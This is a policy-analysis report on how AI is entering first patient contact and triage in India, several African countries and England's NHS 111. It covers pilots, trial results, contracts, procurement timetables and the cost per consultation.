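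The clearest case of AI making contact before staff do is the Hello Mai project in Dewas, a district of Madhya Pradesh. Nai Dunia's *एआई पूछेगा मां और बच्चे की सेहत का हाल* (2026) reported in October that AI asks pregnant women how they feel, what they are eating, and whether they have had their check-ups and are ready for the birth. It raises an alert when it detects danger, and families no longer have to wait for a health worker to visit each time.

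A health worker who follows up an alert checks the AI's judgement, but nobody may look at a case the AI doesn't flag. A woman could report a headache and swollen hands, which can be signs of dangerously high blood pressure in pregnancy, without triggering an alert. The project could therefore work at Level 2 for the women it doesn't flag, even if staff respond to every alert. Its safety depends on whether health workers still make their usual visits and whether someone regularly phones a sample of these women.

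### What the national strategy allows

The health minister launched the national strategy on 17 February 2026, together with a platform for testing health AI, according to Ashoka University's *A National Strategy Takes Shape* (2026). The strategy lists triage among the tasks in which AI could relieve staff shortages "without substituting human judgment". It also classes patient triage, diagnosis and treatment as high-impact uses, and calls for stronger safeguards for these than for managing insurance claims or monitoring programmes.

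One of the strategy's principles is that "humans must always remain in control". A strict reading would rule out Level 2. But the strategy also recommends matching human oversight to a system's risk. A state could argue that it keeps control of an automatic service by monitoring results and having staff ready to step in. Another principle favours responsible innovation over cautious restraint, other things being equal. The strategy could support either view, and it does not define what review a triage decision needs.

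The strategy is also guidance rather than law. Health is a state responsibility in India, and the ministry describes the strategy as a framework that states can adapt. For a state that wanted Level 2, the first obstacle would be the 2020 national telemedicine guidelines rather than the strategy, because the guidelines bar AI from counselling patients or prescribing to them.

Officials' other plans also have AI assist health workers rather than serve as the first point of contact. The ministry's top civil servant said in February that AI "should reduce the burden on our health care workforce" (LatestLY's *AI should reduce burden on our health care workforce*). *'Smart doctor' powers digital health push* (Sharma, 2025) describes a government plan to give clinicians in nearly 70,000 hospitals a decision support tool. HealthVaani, another Wadhwani AI product, answers questions from village health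 workers, though it has only 801 users, according to Wadhwani AI's *An AI Assistant for Frontline Health Workers*.

### Why AI could arrive quickly

A state-owned body built eSanjeevani and runs it centrally, so a change to the symptom form can reach every centre at once. This is an advantage over England, where thousands of practices choose their own software. The form was already supporting 200,000 to 250,000 consultations a day in 2023, the year the service began showing doctors the AI's suggestions. Wadhwani AI has direct access to the development system, which it says helps it release new features faster once they are built.

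It was also exploring LLMs in 2023 to write notes and turn conversations into records. Microsoft, which supplies cloud services to eSanjeevani and has an interest in promoting its own product, says its AI is laying the foundation for better diagnosis support and consultations in more languages. Replacing the fixed form with an LLM that asks the questions would be a small technical step, and it would put eSanjeevani firmly at Level 1. Saving one minute on each consultation would free about 4,200 to 5,000 hours of doctors' time a day, equivalent to 600 to 700 doctors working seven-hour shifts.

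The clinical content has grown much more slowly than the number of users. In 2023, Wadhwani AI aimed to cover more than 1,000 symptoms and 100 diseases. Two years later the form had 300 symptoms, and the company's current page still lists 31 diagnoses. Using an LLM would avoid writing rules for each symptom, but somebody would then have to test it in all 15 languages that eSanjeevani offers. It is therefore plausible that an LLM could be released quickly, but much less plausible that it would be well tested by then.

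### Why the health worker will probably stay

Replacing a health officer with AI would save little, even if the AI were free. If she costs 40,000 rupees a month and sees 25 patients a day on 25 days, her time costs 64 rupees a visit. That is well under £1, whereas a call to England's helpline cost £12 to £16 in 2017. The patient would also lose the examination. A doctor in Nandurbar told Scroll.in that few people there own a thermometer, so many could not tell an AI over the phone whether they had a fever.

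AI also takes up the officer's time if she has to type for it. CNA's *From coughs to X-rays* (2026) reports that expanding AI in rural India depends on fitting it into the routines of overstretched workers. An LLM that asked ten good questions could improve the patient's history, but the officer might still use a quick form when 25 people are waiting.

The doctor on the call is scarcer than the officer and costs more. When no doctor answers, an officer could act on the AI's list of likely diagnoses, and some officers were already prescribing before they reached a doctor. A state could make this official by telling officers to consult the AI first and call a doctor only for certain results. This seems more likely in India than AI replacing the officer, because it saves doctors' time and keeps someone in the room with the patient.

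Forecasters could easily miss such a change because it would count as clinical decision support rather than Level 2, even though millions of patients might no longer speak to a doctor. A forecast about India should therefore also track the share of health-centre patients whom officers treat on AI advice without a doctor's review.

The route from home doesn't involve a health officer, and it is now expanding to specialists. Patients can consult some departments at three of the national AIIMS teaching hospitals from home, and the government plans to add more. Because specialists are so scarce, these hospitals have a strong reason to let AI take the history and turn away people who need a different service. But if the route's share is the same as in 2023, it accounts for about 2% of teleconsultations, or one consultation for every 600 visits to a health centre. Even if AI handled every patient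 on this route without review, India would remain far below a threshold like the 10% in the sample forecast for England.

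## Clinics and hotlines in African countries

Governments in African countries have so far mostly given AI to health workers rather than patients, even though doctors are even scarcer in most of these countries than in India. None of the services in the table has reached Level 3, and only the messaging services for mothers may be at Level 2.

| Country | Service | Who hears the patient first | Level |
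|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda | Babyl, a phone consultation service, until late 2021 | A nurse | 0 |
| Rwanda | Babyl with an AI triage tool, until September 2023 | A nurse, prompted by the AI | 1 |
| Rwanda | Horizon1000, AI tools for clinics | A health worker | 0, with decision support planned |
| Kenya | AI Consult at Penda Health's clinics | A clinical officer | 0, with decision support |
| Uganda | A fever surveillance pilot | A village health worker | 0 |
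| Malawi | The national health hotline | A nurse | 0 |
| Kenya and South Africa | PROMPTS and MomConnect, messaging services for mothers | Software or a help desk | 2 for any health question that software answers alone |

### How Babyl triaged patients in Rwanda

Babylon, the company behind the 2017 chatbot trial in north London, ran Rwanda's largest telemedicine service. It shortened its name there to Babyl because people associated Babylon with the evil place in the Bible, according to Amref's *A digital health service in Rwanda enables patients in remote areas* (2019). The company's AI questioned patients directly in Britain, but only about one person in ten in Rwanda had a smartphone, so Babyl let patients use ordinary phones and employed nurses to call them.

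Rwanda Development Board's *Government of Rwanda, Babyl partner to provide digital healthcare to all Rwandans* (2020) sets out the steps:

1. The patient registers through a text menu on the phone and books an appointment.
2. A clinician, usually a nurse, calls back and asks about the problem.
3. If the patient needs a doctor, the nurse arranges a consultation.
4. Prescriptions arrive by text message, and the patient collects the medicine from a pharmacy.

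In March 2020 the board promised AI at the second step, but Babylon did not announce the triage tool until December 2021. The tool helped nurses ask the right questions, recorded the answers and advised them where to send the patient. If a doctor's appointment followed, the doctor received the record. Because a nurse conducted every call and made the decision, this was Level 1.

Humuza (2026), in *Digital Primary Health in Rwanda*, describes chatbots that triaged patients and recommended treatment, which would have been Level 2. Babylon's own account, which describes less automation, is more convincing because the company was selling AI and would have had a strong reason to advertise the more automated version if it had existed.

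By March 2020, Babyl had two million registered users and had completed a million consultations. It had 2.8 million users by the end of 2022, about a fifth of Rwanda's population, according to Telecare Aware's *Babylon Health files for US Chapter 7 bankruptcy*. The EastAfrican's *UK firm Babylon's woes impact Rwandan healthcare* (2023) gives 3.5 million consultations by August 2023. The company advertised "up to" 4,000 consultations a day, but these totals imply an average of about 2,000 a day between March 2020 and August 2023. Humuza reports that only about half of the first two million registered users had sought care through the service.

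The state paid for Babyl appointments through public health insurance. In 2020 the government signed a ten-year agreement under which Mutuelle de Santé, the subsidised community scheme, would pay for every appointment, according to Postelnicu's *Babylon inks 10-year partnership with Rwandan government*. Patients paid their own share by mobile money and could get laboratory tests at public facilities. Members of the scheme made up more than 80% of Babyl's clients. The Gates Foundation contributed $2.2 million, or less than 80 cents per registered user.

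The care seems to have been good. *The Medium Matters* compared phone and in-person care using 2,532 consultations with people pretending to have malaria or a respiratory infection. Care by phone was better for the respiratory infection and equally good for malaria. Vota (2025), in *Babyl Paradox*, reports that the phone staff asked 60% to 100% more questions in consultations that were 30% shorter. They were also less likely to give antibiotics to patients who asked for them without needing them. Staff credited the call centres, which were quieter and had fewer distractions than a busy clinic.

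This is encouraging for anyone who wants to move first contact to the phone. But the study compared two ways of reaching a human clinician, so it cannot show whether the AI tool helped. Its tests also used two common illnesses, so they cannot show how often phone staff missed a rare emergency.

### What happened when Babylon failed

Babylon's Rwandan patients lost their service because the company was losing money elsewhere. Its operating loss in 2022 was $369.8 million, allAfrica reported. The New York Stock Exchange delisted it in June 2023, and a rescue deal collapsed on 7 August. That day, Rwanda's health minister met the head of Babyl to draw up a contingency plan.

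Babyl's managing director said consultations were continuing while she looked for new investors. The ministry told sick people to go promptly to the nearest health facility. A former employee told allAfrica that operations stopped around 7 September, three and a half years into the ten-year agreement. More than 600 people had worked for the service. Humuza describes the stoppage more mildly, as a halt for "system redesign".

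Vota writes that 20% of Rwandans lost access to digital health services overnight, but that figure includes everyone who had registered, even people who never called. Babyl's 2,000 to 4,000 daily consultations, spread evenly over Rwanda's 499 health centres, would have meant four to eight extra patients per centre per day. Some centres must have had far more, but the system as a whole could probably absorb them because the health centres had stayed open and kept their staff. Losing a Level 3 service would be much more dangerous if the government had cut the staffed alternative.

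Rural patients who went back to the health centre again had to spend the 2,000 to 3,000 Rwandan francs (about $2 to $3) per visit that Babyl had saved them. Health centre staff had never been able to see Babyl's consultation records, so they did not know what its doctors had prescribed or why they had referred someone. Keeping its information separate from the public system made Babyl easy to start, but left that system little to take over.

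Humuza's interviews took place between October 2022 and January 2023, while Babyl was still running. All the participants over 50 had needed an agent, a local helper, to register, but five of the 12 health centres in the study had no agent. One person who had given up on Babyl said the medicine worked but the process was "too confusing to use again". The service also did not cover young children or long-term illnesses such as diabetes, so many people had to use the health centre anyway.

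Only 12 people over 50 took part in the group discussions, and some of the study's percentages for rural and urban users contradict each other, so the direction of the findings is more reliable than their size. Still, these people had trouble even with a service in which a nurse phoned them and asked the questions. An AI chat that required typing would exclude more of them. A voice service on an ordinary phone might exclude fewer, if it could skip the complicated registration.

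Rwanda went from Level 0 to Level 1 and back within two years. A forecast should require a service to stay at a level for a minimum period, such as 12 months, so that a brief launch doesn't count as a lasting change.

### Horizon1000 and the planned health adviser

Rwanda's next large project is Horizon1000, a $50 million programme that the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced in January 2026. They aim to bring AI tools to 1,000 primary care clinics and the communities around them by 2028. Rwanda had only 510 primary health facilities when Babyl was operating, so the programme will have to include other countries to reach that target. Cullinan reports that it will expand to Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria.

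*Gates Foundation, OpenAI unveil $50 million 'Horizon 1000' initiative* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Gates has promised the tools will support health workers and "not replace them". The planned uses include better diagnosis, less paperwork and better allocation of staff and supplies. Rwanda's technology minister also wants decision support for community health workers, who see malaria in about 70% of their cases.

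But at Davos Gates went further, saying that people in Africa should have a free AI "health advisor" that would summarise their earlier conversations when they reached a clinic. That would be Level 1 if a clinician then decided what to do. Gates also wants patients to know when to come in. If the adviser told someone with a fever to wait until Monday, that would be a Level 2 disposition. His written announcement includes tools for "people's homes", so a move towards patients would fit the programme's stated aims even though its first tools are for staff.

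Horizon1000 appears to have no public list of its first clinics and no published results. During Bill Gates's visit in July 2026, Rwanda's health ministry credited its National Health Intelligence Centre with shorter waits and faster emergency dispatch, according to allAfrica's *Bill Gates Visits Rwanda's Health Intelligence Centre* (2026). The ministry gave no figures. The centre opened in April 2025, nine months before Horizon1000 was announced, so its record is not evidence about the programme.

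The target counts clinics, however much they use AI, so a clinic could qualify whether it used AI in every consultation or had one nurse who rarely used it. The budget comes to $50,000 per clinic, part of it in technology and technical support rather than cash. Kenya's experience suggests that very little of this needs to be spent on running the AI model.

### AI Consult at Penda Health in Kenya

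Penda Health runs 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers see most of the patients. These officers have three years of training and a year's internship. Penda's AI Consult works inside the electronic record. When an officer finishes typing in a field such as the patient's main complaint, the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends the notes so far to a language model, GPT-4o in the published studies. The model responds with one of three colours:

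- Green means it has no concerns.
- Yellow means it has advice, which the officer can open or ignore.
- Red means it suspects a serious error, and the officer has to read the warning before going on.

The officer makes every decision. In an earlier version, officers had to click a button to get advice, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. Penda made the checks automatic and then had to limit the number of red alerts, because clinicians start to ignore warnings that appear too often.

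*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without AI Consult at 15 clinics. Based on independent doctors' ratings of the records, officers with the tool made 32% fewer errors in taking histories, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment than those without it.

The tool prevented one diagnostic error in about every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. Those figures imply that officers without it made a diagnostic error in roughly a third of visits and a treatment error in more than half. With so many errors, even an imperfect checker could be useful. However, patients did not clearly notice a difference. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other group, a gap that could be due to chance.

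Staff of Penda and OpenAI did most of the work, and the doctors judged written notes rather than the consultations. A tool that reminds officers to write more will improve their notes even if it doesn't change how they treat patients. The natural next step was therefore a randomised trial of patient outcomes.

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult between April and July 2025, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without AI. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but this difference could also be due to chance, since the plausible range ran from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

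The officers' notes, diagnoses and treatment plans were again better with AI. A large effect on short-term outcomes is unlikely, but a modest one is possible. Penda already audited its clinicians regularly, so a weaker clinic might gain more. Most primary care patients recover whatever the clinician does, so any benefit is hard to detect. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting a modest difference in deaths and hospital admissions would require more than 100,000 patients.

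Officers also ignored much good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them wholly or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. In the experts' view, 72% of the officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified.

These results are no evidence that AI could safely bypass the clinician and be the first point of contact. AI Consult did not interact with patients and worked from what an officer had asked, seen and measured. The trial also excluded anyone who needed emergency treatment on arrival. The experts judged about 4% of the alerts somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate, and officers at Penda could reject those.

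WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a clinical officer named Njeri who heard a whooshing sound in a baby's chest and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. She credits AI Consult with helping her catch a problem she would otherwise have missed. An AI questioning the child's mother by phone might have flagged a possible problem, but only someone with a stethoscope could have heard the sound.

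Running the model cost four cents per patient. A clinic with Penda's average of about 60 visits a day would pay around $900 a year, less than 2% of Horizon1000's $50,000. But AI Consult depends on officers typing their notes as they work, which Penda's had done since 2017. Someone would have to pay for computers, a reliable connection and training before a clinic that still uses paper could use it.

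### The Ugandan fever pilot

Uganda's Village Health Teams are community health workers who are often the first people to hear about a fever. In 2026 a pilot in four districts used AI to help track illnesses that cause fever. Whitehead (2026) reports in *Ugandan AI Health Pilot Records High Agreement With Community Workers* that the system's judgements agreed closely with those of the health workers.

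Surveillance detects outbreaks across a population, whereas triage determines what one patient should do. If ten children in a village develop a fever in the same week, a surveillance system can alert the district even if its assessment of each child is uncertain, but a triage system has to correctly identify the one who needs hospital care.

High agreement with health workers is also a weak test of the AI's accuracy, as it was with NHS 111's past dispositions. Suppose health workers judge 80% of cases correctly and the AI agrees with them 90% of the time. The AI could be right in as few as 70% of cases, if it disagrees only when the workers are right, or as many as 90%, if it disagrees only when they are wrong and is right each time. Laboratory tests or follow-up visits would show which figure is closer to its actual accuracy. Until then, the pilot supports using AI to assist Village Health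 Teams but provides little support for having patients consult it first.

### Hotlines and text messages

Malawi's nurse-run hotline could move up a level more easily than a clinic could, because its service is already a phone conversation. AI could question callers while they wait and show the nurse a summary, which would be Level 1.

Messaging services for pregnant women and new mothers are closer to Level 2. South Africa's health department launched MomConnect in 2014. It sends women information suited to their stage of pregnancy and lets them ask a help desk questions. The Kenyan non-profit Jacaranda Health runs a similar text message service called PROMPTS. Its software sorts questions by urgency so that help desk staff can respond first to those that mention danger signs.

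These services need a rule for passing messages to a person, and that rule largely determines how safe they are. Suppose women send 10,000 questions, 200 of them urgent, and the software passes 90% of the urgent ones and 5% of the rest to staff. Staff would read 670 messages instead of 10,000, a 93% reduction, and 180 of those would be urgent. The other 9,330 would get only an automatic answer, including 20 from women who needed urgent care.

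Finding those 20 missed emergencies takes a lot of work. If staff read a random 5% of the unflagged messages, or about 470, they would find one missed emergency on average. A service that found none in such a sample could still be missing many. It would do better to keep sampling for months, or to trace women who later went to hospital and check what the software had told them.

As with the Hello Mai project in India, the level depends on what happens to the women the software doesn't flag. If the software only changes the order in which staff read messages, every woman still gets a human answer. If it answers a question about bleeding or a headache by itself, the service is at Level 2. Automatic replies about clinic opening hours should not count, because they involve no decision about care. A forecaster needs the number of health questions that the software answered alone. Such services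 most often publicise the number of registered mothers, which is as poor a measure of the AI's role as Babyl's registrations were of its use.

### Whether African countries can leap ahead

Many Africans got a mobile phone without ever having had a landline. Supporters of AI hope for a similar leap in health care, in which countries with few doctors skip training enough of them. The idea has some support, since these countries have fewer old computer systems to replace, and a government with one main public insurer can cover most of the population with one agreement, as Rwanda did. Babyl signed up two million people in about four years. allAfrica's *Bill Gates Urges Early AI Rollout in Africa to Narrow Health Gap* (2026) reports that Gates also made a moral case in July, warning that AI will serve rich countries first if it takes its normal course.

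But Babyl's history is as much evidence against the leap as for it. The company used AI to question patients in Britain but hired nurses to do it in Rwanda. Few Rwandans had the phones its chatbot required, and many needed a person's help even to register. Weak existing services allowed Babyl to grow quickly in Rwanda but did not make it more automated.

Telemedicine in Africa did not leap ahead after Covid-19 either. Jean-Philbert Nsengimana, who chairs the Africa HealthTech Summit, said in allAfrica's *Nsengimana* (2026) that telemedicine use grew about 40-fold in some rich markets and about threefold in Africa. These multiples are a crude measure because they depend on where each market started, but he wants faster adoption and has no reason to play down Africa's progress. He blames fragmentation in particular. Each country builds its own systems and restricts access to its data, so a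 company that succeeds in Rwanda has to start again in Kenya.

Triage is useful only if the patient can get the care it recommends. Babyl's doctors sometimes prescribed medicine that the patient's health centre had run out of. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that, in low- and middle-income countries, 60% of deaths from treatable conditions occur among people who had already reached the health system. Better first contact could help some of these patients by sending them to the right place sooner. Most would have needed better care after they arrived, which is what AI Consult is meant to improve.

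Language is another obstacle, which human staff have so far hidden. Babylon adapted its triage tool to Rwanda, but a nurse spoke to the patient and entered the answers, so the AI did not have to understand spoken Kinyarwanda, the national language. PATH's *New study examines how generative AI can assist community health workers* describes a trial in which general chatbots answered health questions in Kinyarwanda and an expert panel judged the answers. The health workers did not see the chatbots' answers, a sensible precaution that shows how much testing remains before an AI could answer patients in Kinyarwanda on its own. South Africa and Nigeria would each need such tests in several languages.

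A service's survival also depends on who funds and owns it. *Bill Gates scommette un miliardo di dollari sull'IA per salvare la salute* (Rinaldi, 2026) reports that in September the Gates Foundation announced $1 billion over two years for AI in health, education and agriculture. With that much money available, new pilots are unlikely to be stopped by a lack of funding, but many could end at once if one donor's priorities change. Humuza blames donor dependence for Babyl's closure, although the known grant was small and the collapse began with the parent company. In either case, Rwanda did not control the funding or the parent company.

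A government can design the service to reduce this risk. Penda can replace GPT-4o with another company's model because AI Consult relies on written instructions to a general model. If Rwanda owned the phone number, the patient records and the triage rules, it could change suppliers without closing the service.

Weak existing services probably speed up the first pilots and the spread of decision support, but not the national rollout of Level 2. Level 2 may have its best chance in the hours when nobody answers calls. Babyl's clinicians worked from 7am to 7pm, Monday to Saturday, which left 96 of the week's 168 hours uncovered. An AI voice line at night would replace no one, so a government could defend it more easily than one that put nurses out of work.

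## How contracts and budgets set the dates

A government that decides to use AI at first contact may still have to add it to a service that another organisation runs under a long contract. A new NHS 111 contract takes about two years from first notice to first call, and some that began in April 2026 could last into the 2030s. The government can add AI sooner by changing an existing contract or using a national platform such as the NHS App. India can skip most of these steps because a state-owned body builds eSanjeevani. In many African countries, the timing depends on when a grant ends and who pays afterwards.

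### From first notice to live service

Local NHS bodies called integrated care boards (ICBs) buy 111 services for their areas. NHS North East London ICB's *North East London 111 Service Market Engagement Event* (2024) gave suppliers the planned timetable below. The actual dates come from the board's tender notice, *North East London 111 IUC Contract* (2025), and the Independent Patient Choice and Procurement Panel's *Review of a proposed contract award* (2026).

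| Step | Plan in October 2024 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Consult suppliers and write the specification | June 2024 to January 2025 | First public notices in October 2024 |
| Invite bids | April to June 2025 | 28 April to 21 July 2025 |
| Choose a winner | September or October 2025 | Bidders told on 14 November 2025 |
| Prepare the new service | November 2025 to July 2026 | A losing bidder challenged the decision on 25 November |
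| Go live | 1 August 2026 | Old contract extended to 31 March 2027 |

The plan allowed 22 months between the first public notice and the launch, including nine for the winner to prepare. London Ambulance Service, which already ran the line, won with a score of 82.85%. HealthHero, a private company that scored 77.18%, objected that the winner's bid had left out a mandatory post, a "transformation lead" who would manage changes to the service. The evaluators had noticed the omission, and one called it "a major oversight", but they still rated the answer good.

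The board took more than four months to reply to HealthHero and stood by its decision. In July 2026 the panel found that the board should have considered whether to reject the bid and had not properly recorded its reasons for several scores. It advised the board to evaluate those answers again. Preparing for an April 2027 launch would take nine months, so it would have had to start that month. London Ambulance Service would need less time than a newcomer, but a further extension looks likely.

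The dispute had nothing to do with AI, but a tender for AI triage would give losing bidders more to challenge, because evaluators would have to explain in writing why they judged one system safe enough and another not. A planned launch date is therefore better treated as the earliest possible date.

Smaller purchases move faster. Yorkshire Ambulance Service's *YAS 277 2023_24 999 & NHS111 Remote Clinical Support* (2024) gave suppliers first notice in June 2024 of a subcontract to assess some less urgent 999 and 111 callers by phone. The service published the award on 3 December, less than six months later. Buyers also move faster under pressure. NHS England's *National Pathways Light & 111 Resilience Support Model* (2022), which sought extra 111 capacity in the autumn of 2022, gave bidders 22 days, compared with the 12 weeks North East London had given. A very bad winter could therefore bring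 AI onto the phones sooner than any normal timetable suggests.

### Contracts that could last until 2033

Boards can avoid the two-year process by reappointing the existing provider. Under the rules for buying NHS health services, they can do this without competition if the provider is performing well enough and the new contract isn't considerably different from the old one. According to *NHS Integrated 111 and Urgent Care Service (Yorkshire and Humber)*, an official notice copied on the tender-tracking site Stotles, the lead board approved the award to Yorkshire Ambulance Service on 3 March 2026 for a contract starting less than a month later, on 1 April. The provider had scored 76% in the board's review, against a pass mark of 70%.

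| Service | Start | End | Value | How the buyer chose the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yorkshire and Humber 111 | April 2026 | March 2031, or March 2033 if extended | £191.1 million | Without competition |
| Thames Valley 111 | April 2026 | Five years later | £73.3 million | Without competition |
| Dorset 111 and other urgent care | April 2026 | March 2027 | £20.3 million | Without competition |
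| North East London 111 | After March 2027 | Three to seven years later | £126.8 million over seven years | Competition, part of which the panel advised repeating |
| NHS App development | May 2026 | March 2028 | Up to £160 million | Competition |

The quick route suits services that stay the same. Stotles' *111 and Integrated Urgent Care Service*, a copy of the Thames Valley notice, describes the new arrangements as "like for like". A board that wanted AI to replace most of its call handlers might not qualify and would then have to hold a competition.

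Stotles' *Dorset Integrated Urgent Care Service (DIUCS)* shows a one-year term, which gives Dorset's board another decision to make by April 2027. The board could bring in AI then, but boards often extend existing contracts instead. Stotles' *Integrated Urgent Care* records that the contract in Suffolk and North East Essex had been extended by two years and would expire in October 2025, with no further extensions available. In spring 2026, the wider region was still asking providers to comment on its plans, according to Stotles' *Norfolk, Suffolk and Essex Integrated Urgent Care Service*.

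Consulting suppliers doesn't always lead to a competition either. BOB ICB (2023), the board for most of the Thames Valley area, asked suppliers for their views in June 2023, but the existing provider kept the work. Treating every expiry date or supplier event as a likely start date for AI would make a forecaster wrong most of the time.

### What the contracts require about NHS Pathways

Every NHS 111 service uses NHS Pathways, according to NHS England, and each provider needs a licence that sets training and operating requirements. But the national rules for buying triage software, in NHS England's *Integrated Urgent Care Service Specification* (2017), don't name NHS Pathways. They call for software that the NHS in England has robustly tested, that is safe for the staff who will use it, and that can send an ambulance electronically. The specification also let boards buy local systems for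 a limited time, because a new national triage platform was due in 2019.

Contracts Finder's *SWL Integrated Urgent Care Services Specification* (2021), a local document for South West London, repeats almost the same standards. But the 2026 Thames Valley notice describes the decision support system and its questions as "nationally mandated". So a board might interpret the older specifications as allowing another system, but it would probably need NHS England's agreement to use one.

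A provider also can't buy software for 111 until someone has tested it in the NHS, so a new AI system needs a pilot first. The current trials in GP surgeries may not count as adequate testing for 111, whose callers are more likely to have an emergency.

NHS England could also bring AI to every 111 provider and half of England's ambulance services at once, by adding a machine-learned model to the NHS Pathways system they share and releasing it as a software update. The health department owns NHS Pathways, NHS England runs it, and the South West London specification requires the provider to keep up with new releases of its triage software. No board would have to hold a tender, though NHS England might need to hold one to get the model built. It has used outside developers before, under a contract that ran from December 2021 to December 2025 (Contracts Finder, 2022).

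### Three ways for AI to enter

A board has the most control when it writes a new contract. It can require the AI to work in particular languages, set the evidence a supplier must provide and insist on a staffed backup. When North East London, an area with more than 200 languages, consulted local primary care, people asked whether AI triage would work only in English and what would happen if an "AI front door" failed. A board can settle both questions before it invites bids. But this is slow, because each area has to go through the process separately and many won't start for years.

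A change inside an existing contract is faster. In late 2023, North East London's 111 line added software that interprets speech, nearly three years before the old contract was due to end. The software runs on a phone platform that serves all of London. Callers give their age and the reason for their call. If they mention a dental problem, repeat medication or sexual health, the system can offer them an online service. Children under five, people over 80 and anyone who has called in the past three days go straight to a call handler.

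By October 2024 the software was moving an average of 3,800 calls a month online in North East London, equivalent to about 5% of the 73,000 patients who now use the service each month. It recognises topics but doesn't judge urgency, so it routes calls rather than triaging them. But callers already talk to a machine, and adding questions about symptoms would be a much smaller purchase than a new 111 service.

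Payment terms can hinder such changes. During the North East London tender, one bidder asked how the board would fund digital improvements that changed the number of calls. The board's answer included a transformation board and the transformation lead whose absence later caused the dispute. A provider paid per call loses income when AI reduces the number of calls it handles. If the provider is paid a fixed sum, it keeps the savings, and the board gets nothing back until it renegotiates the price.

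The remaining route is a national platform that reaches patients before any local provider does. NHS England's planned phone system for 111, 999 and the vaccination line 119 could become one. As well as automating 111 calls, the supplier may route them and run a single virtual contact centre. In the latest step, NHS England asked suppliers for information in July (*NHS Urgent & Emergency Care (UEC) Managed Telephony Services*, 2026). It expects to run the procurement in 2027/28. A delay like North East London's would push the illustrative start date from January 2029 to September 2029 or later.

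Local contracts could complicate such a platform. The Yorkshire and Humber boards justified buying call-handling technology and clinical assessment together by arguing that separating them would be unsafe. If a national system took over the first questions, NHS England and the boards would have to agree who was responsible when information went missing between that system and the local service.

### Why the app can move before the phone line

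The NHS App already has a contract that allows this work. It runs from 1 May 2026 to 31 March 2028, according to HTN's *NHS App £160 million contract awarded to IBM* (2026). *NHS England Selects IBM as the Key Delivery Partner* (Lewis and Spatharou, 2026) describes plans for patients to get appointments "after intelligent AI navigation". Both authors work for IBM, so this is a supplier's account of its own project, but it shows that AI triage is part of the plan.

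NHS England has also shown that it can expand app work by adding to an existing contract. Contracts Finder (2025) records that it added £26.2 million to IBM's previous contract, a 50% increase on the original £52.4 million. The money for the next stage is also national. Global Government Forum's *UK National Health Service to use AI for faster care delivery* (2026) describes a £10 billion technology programme that includes AI triage. The NHS estimates that the programme will bring £41 billion in benefits over ten years. The boards that buy 111 services have already committed much of their urgent-care money to call handlers and nurses.

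One weak point in the app's timetable is that IBM's contract ends on 31 March 2028, just as the national deadline for AI triage arrives. Changing the main supplier in the last months of the rollout would be risky, so NHS England will probably extend the contract or choose IBM again.

IBM's contract also may not pay for the triage software, which in the trials comes from other companies. A separate national purchase that followed North East London's timetable would have needed its first notice by June 2026 for the software to be ready for April 2028. NHS England can move faster. According to HTN, it allowed about seven months from the end of supplier consultation to the start of work for a £160,000 contract connected with diagnostic tests at its planned online hospital. Even at that speed, it would have to finish consulting triage suppliers by about September 2027. If no notice has appeared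 by then, and practices are not buying the software themselves, the April 2028 deadline will be in serious doubt.

### Software the state builds itself

eSanjeevani's developers don't need a new tender each time they add a function. They introduced its diagnostic AI while the service was running and could add an LLM in the same way. The running cost is unlikely to stop them. At the four cents per patient that Penda Health paid in Kenya, AI support for 250,000 to 300,000 consultations a day would cost about $3.7 million to $4.4 million a year. A spoken conversation in 15 languages would cost more than checking typed notes, but even several times that amount is small for a national service.

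Building software within the state also removes some useful checks. In a tender, the buyer has to write down what the software must do, and a competitor can challenge the result, as HealthHero did. Nobody can bring such a challenge when a state body updates its own form. Forecasters lose early warning too, because England's notices can reveal a plan two years ahead, while an Indian update might become public only on the day it starts.

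Not all of India's public services have this advantage. Contractors run the 104 helplines in some states, and those states would have to change a contract or write a new one before AI could answer calls. The government also still depends on outside companies. If eSanjeevani used a commercial LLM, the government would own the form but not the model that generates the questions.

### When the grant ends

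Grants let a health ministry start using AI before it has found money in its own budget. Horizon1000 aims to reach its clinics by 2028, and the Gates Foundation's wider $1 billion commitment covers two years from September 2026. Funding from both could therefore dwindle around 2028, when many of the services it pays for have only just become routine.

The AI model would be cheap to keep running. In a country of 14 million people, two AI-supported visits per person per year at Penda's rate would cost about $1.1 million, or eight cents a person. WHO estimated that closing Africa's staff shortage would cost roughly $4 a person. But the service will stop if the ministry can't also pay for the computers, connections and training that the model depends on.

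A ministry that wants to keep a grant-funded service running in 2029 has to put the full cost in a budget that it will probably draft in 2028. A budget line that covers staff and equipment would be much better evidence that the service will last than a launch event. Rwanda's ten-year insurance agreement with Babyl settled who would pay, but the service still closed when its parent company failed. A forecaster therefore needs to check both that a public body has agreed to pay and that another operator could take over.

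### What each contact costs

North East London's contract costs about £21, before VAT, for each patient who uses the service in a month. The award notice, NHS North East London ICB's *North East London 111 IUC Contract* (2025), gives £63.9 million for the first three years, which would make the cost per patient about £24. The notices are inconsistent about VAT, which may explain the difference. Both figures include nurses, doctors and night cover as well as the first conversation.

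Beside £21, a few pence for an AI model looks like a huge saving. A fairer comparison includes the cost of setting up and monitoring the AI, and of the patients it passes to staff:

cost per patient = model cost + (yearly fixed cost ÷ patients per year) + (share who still need staff × £21)

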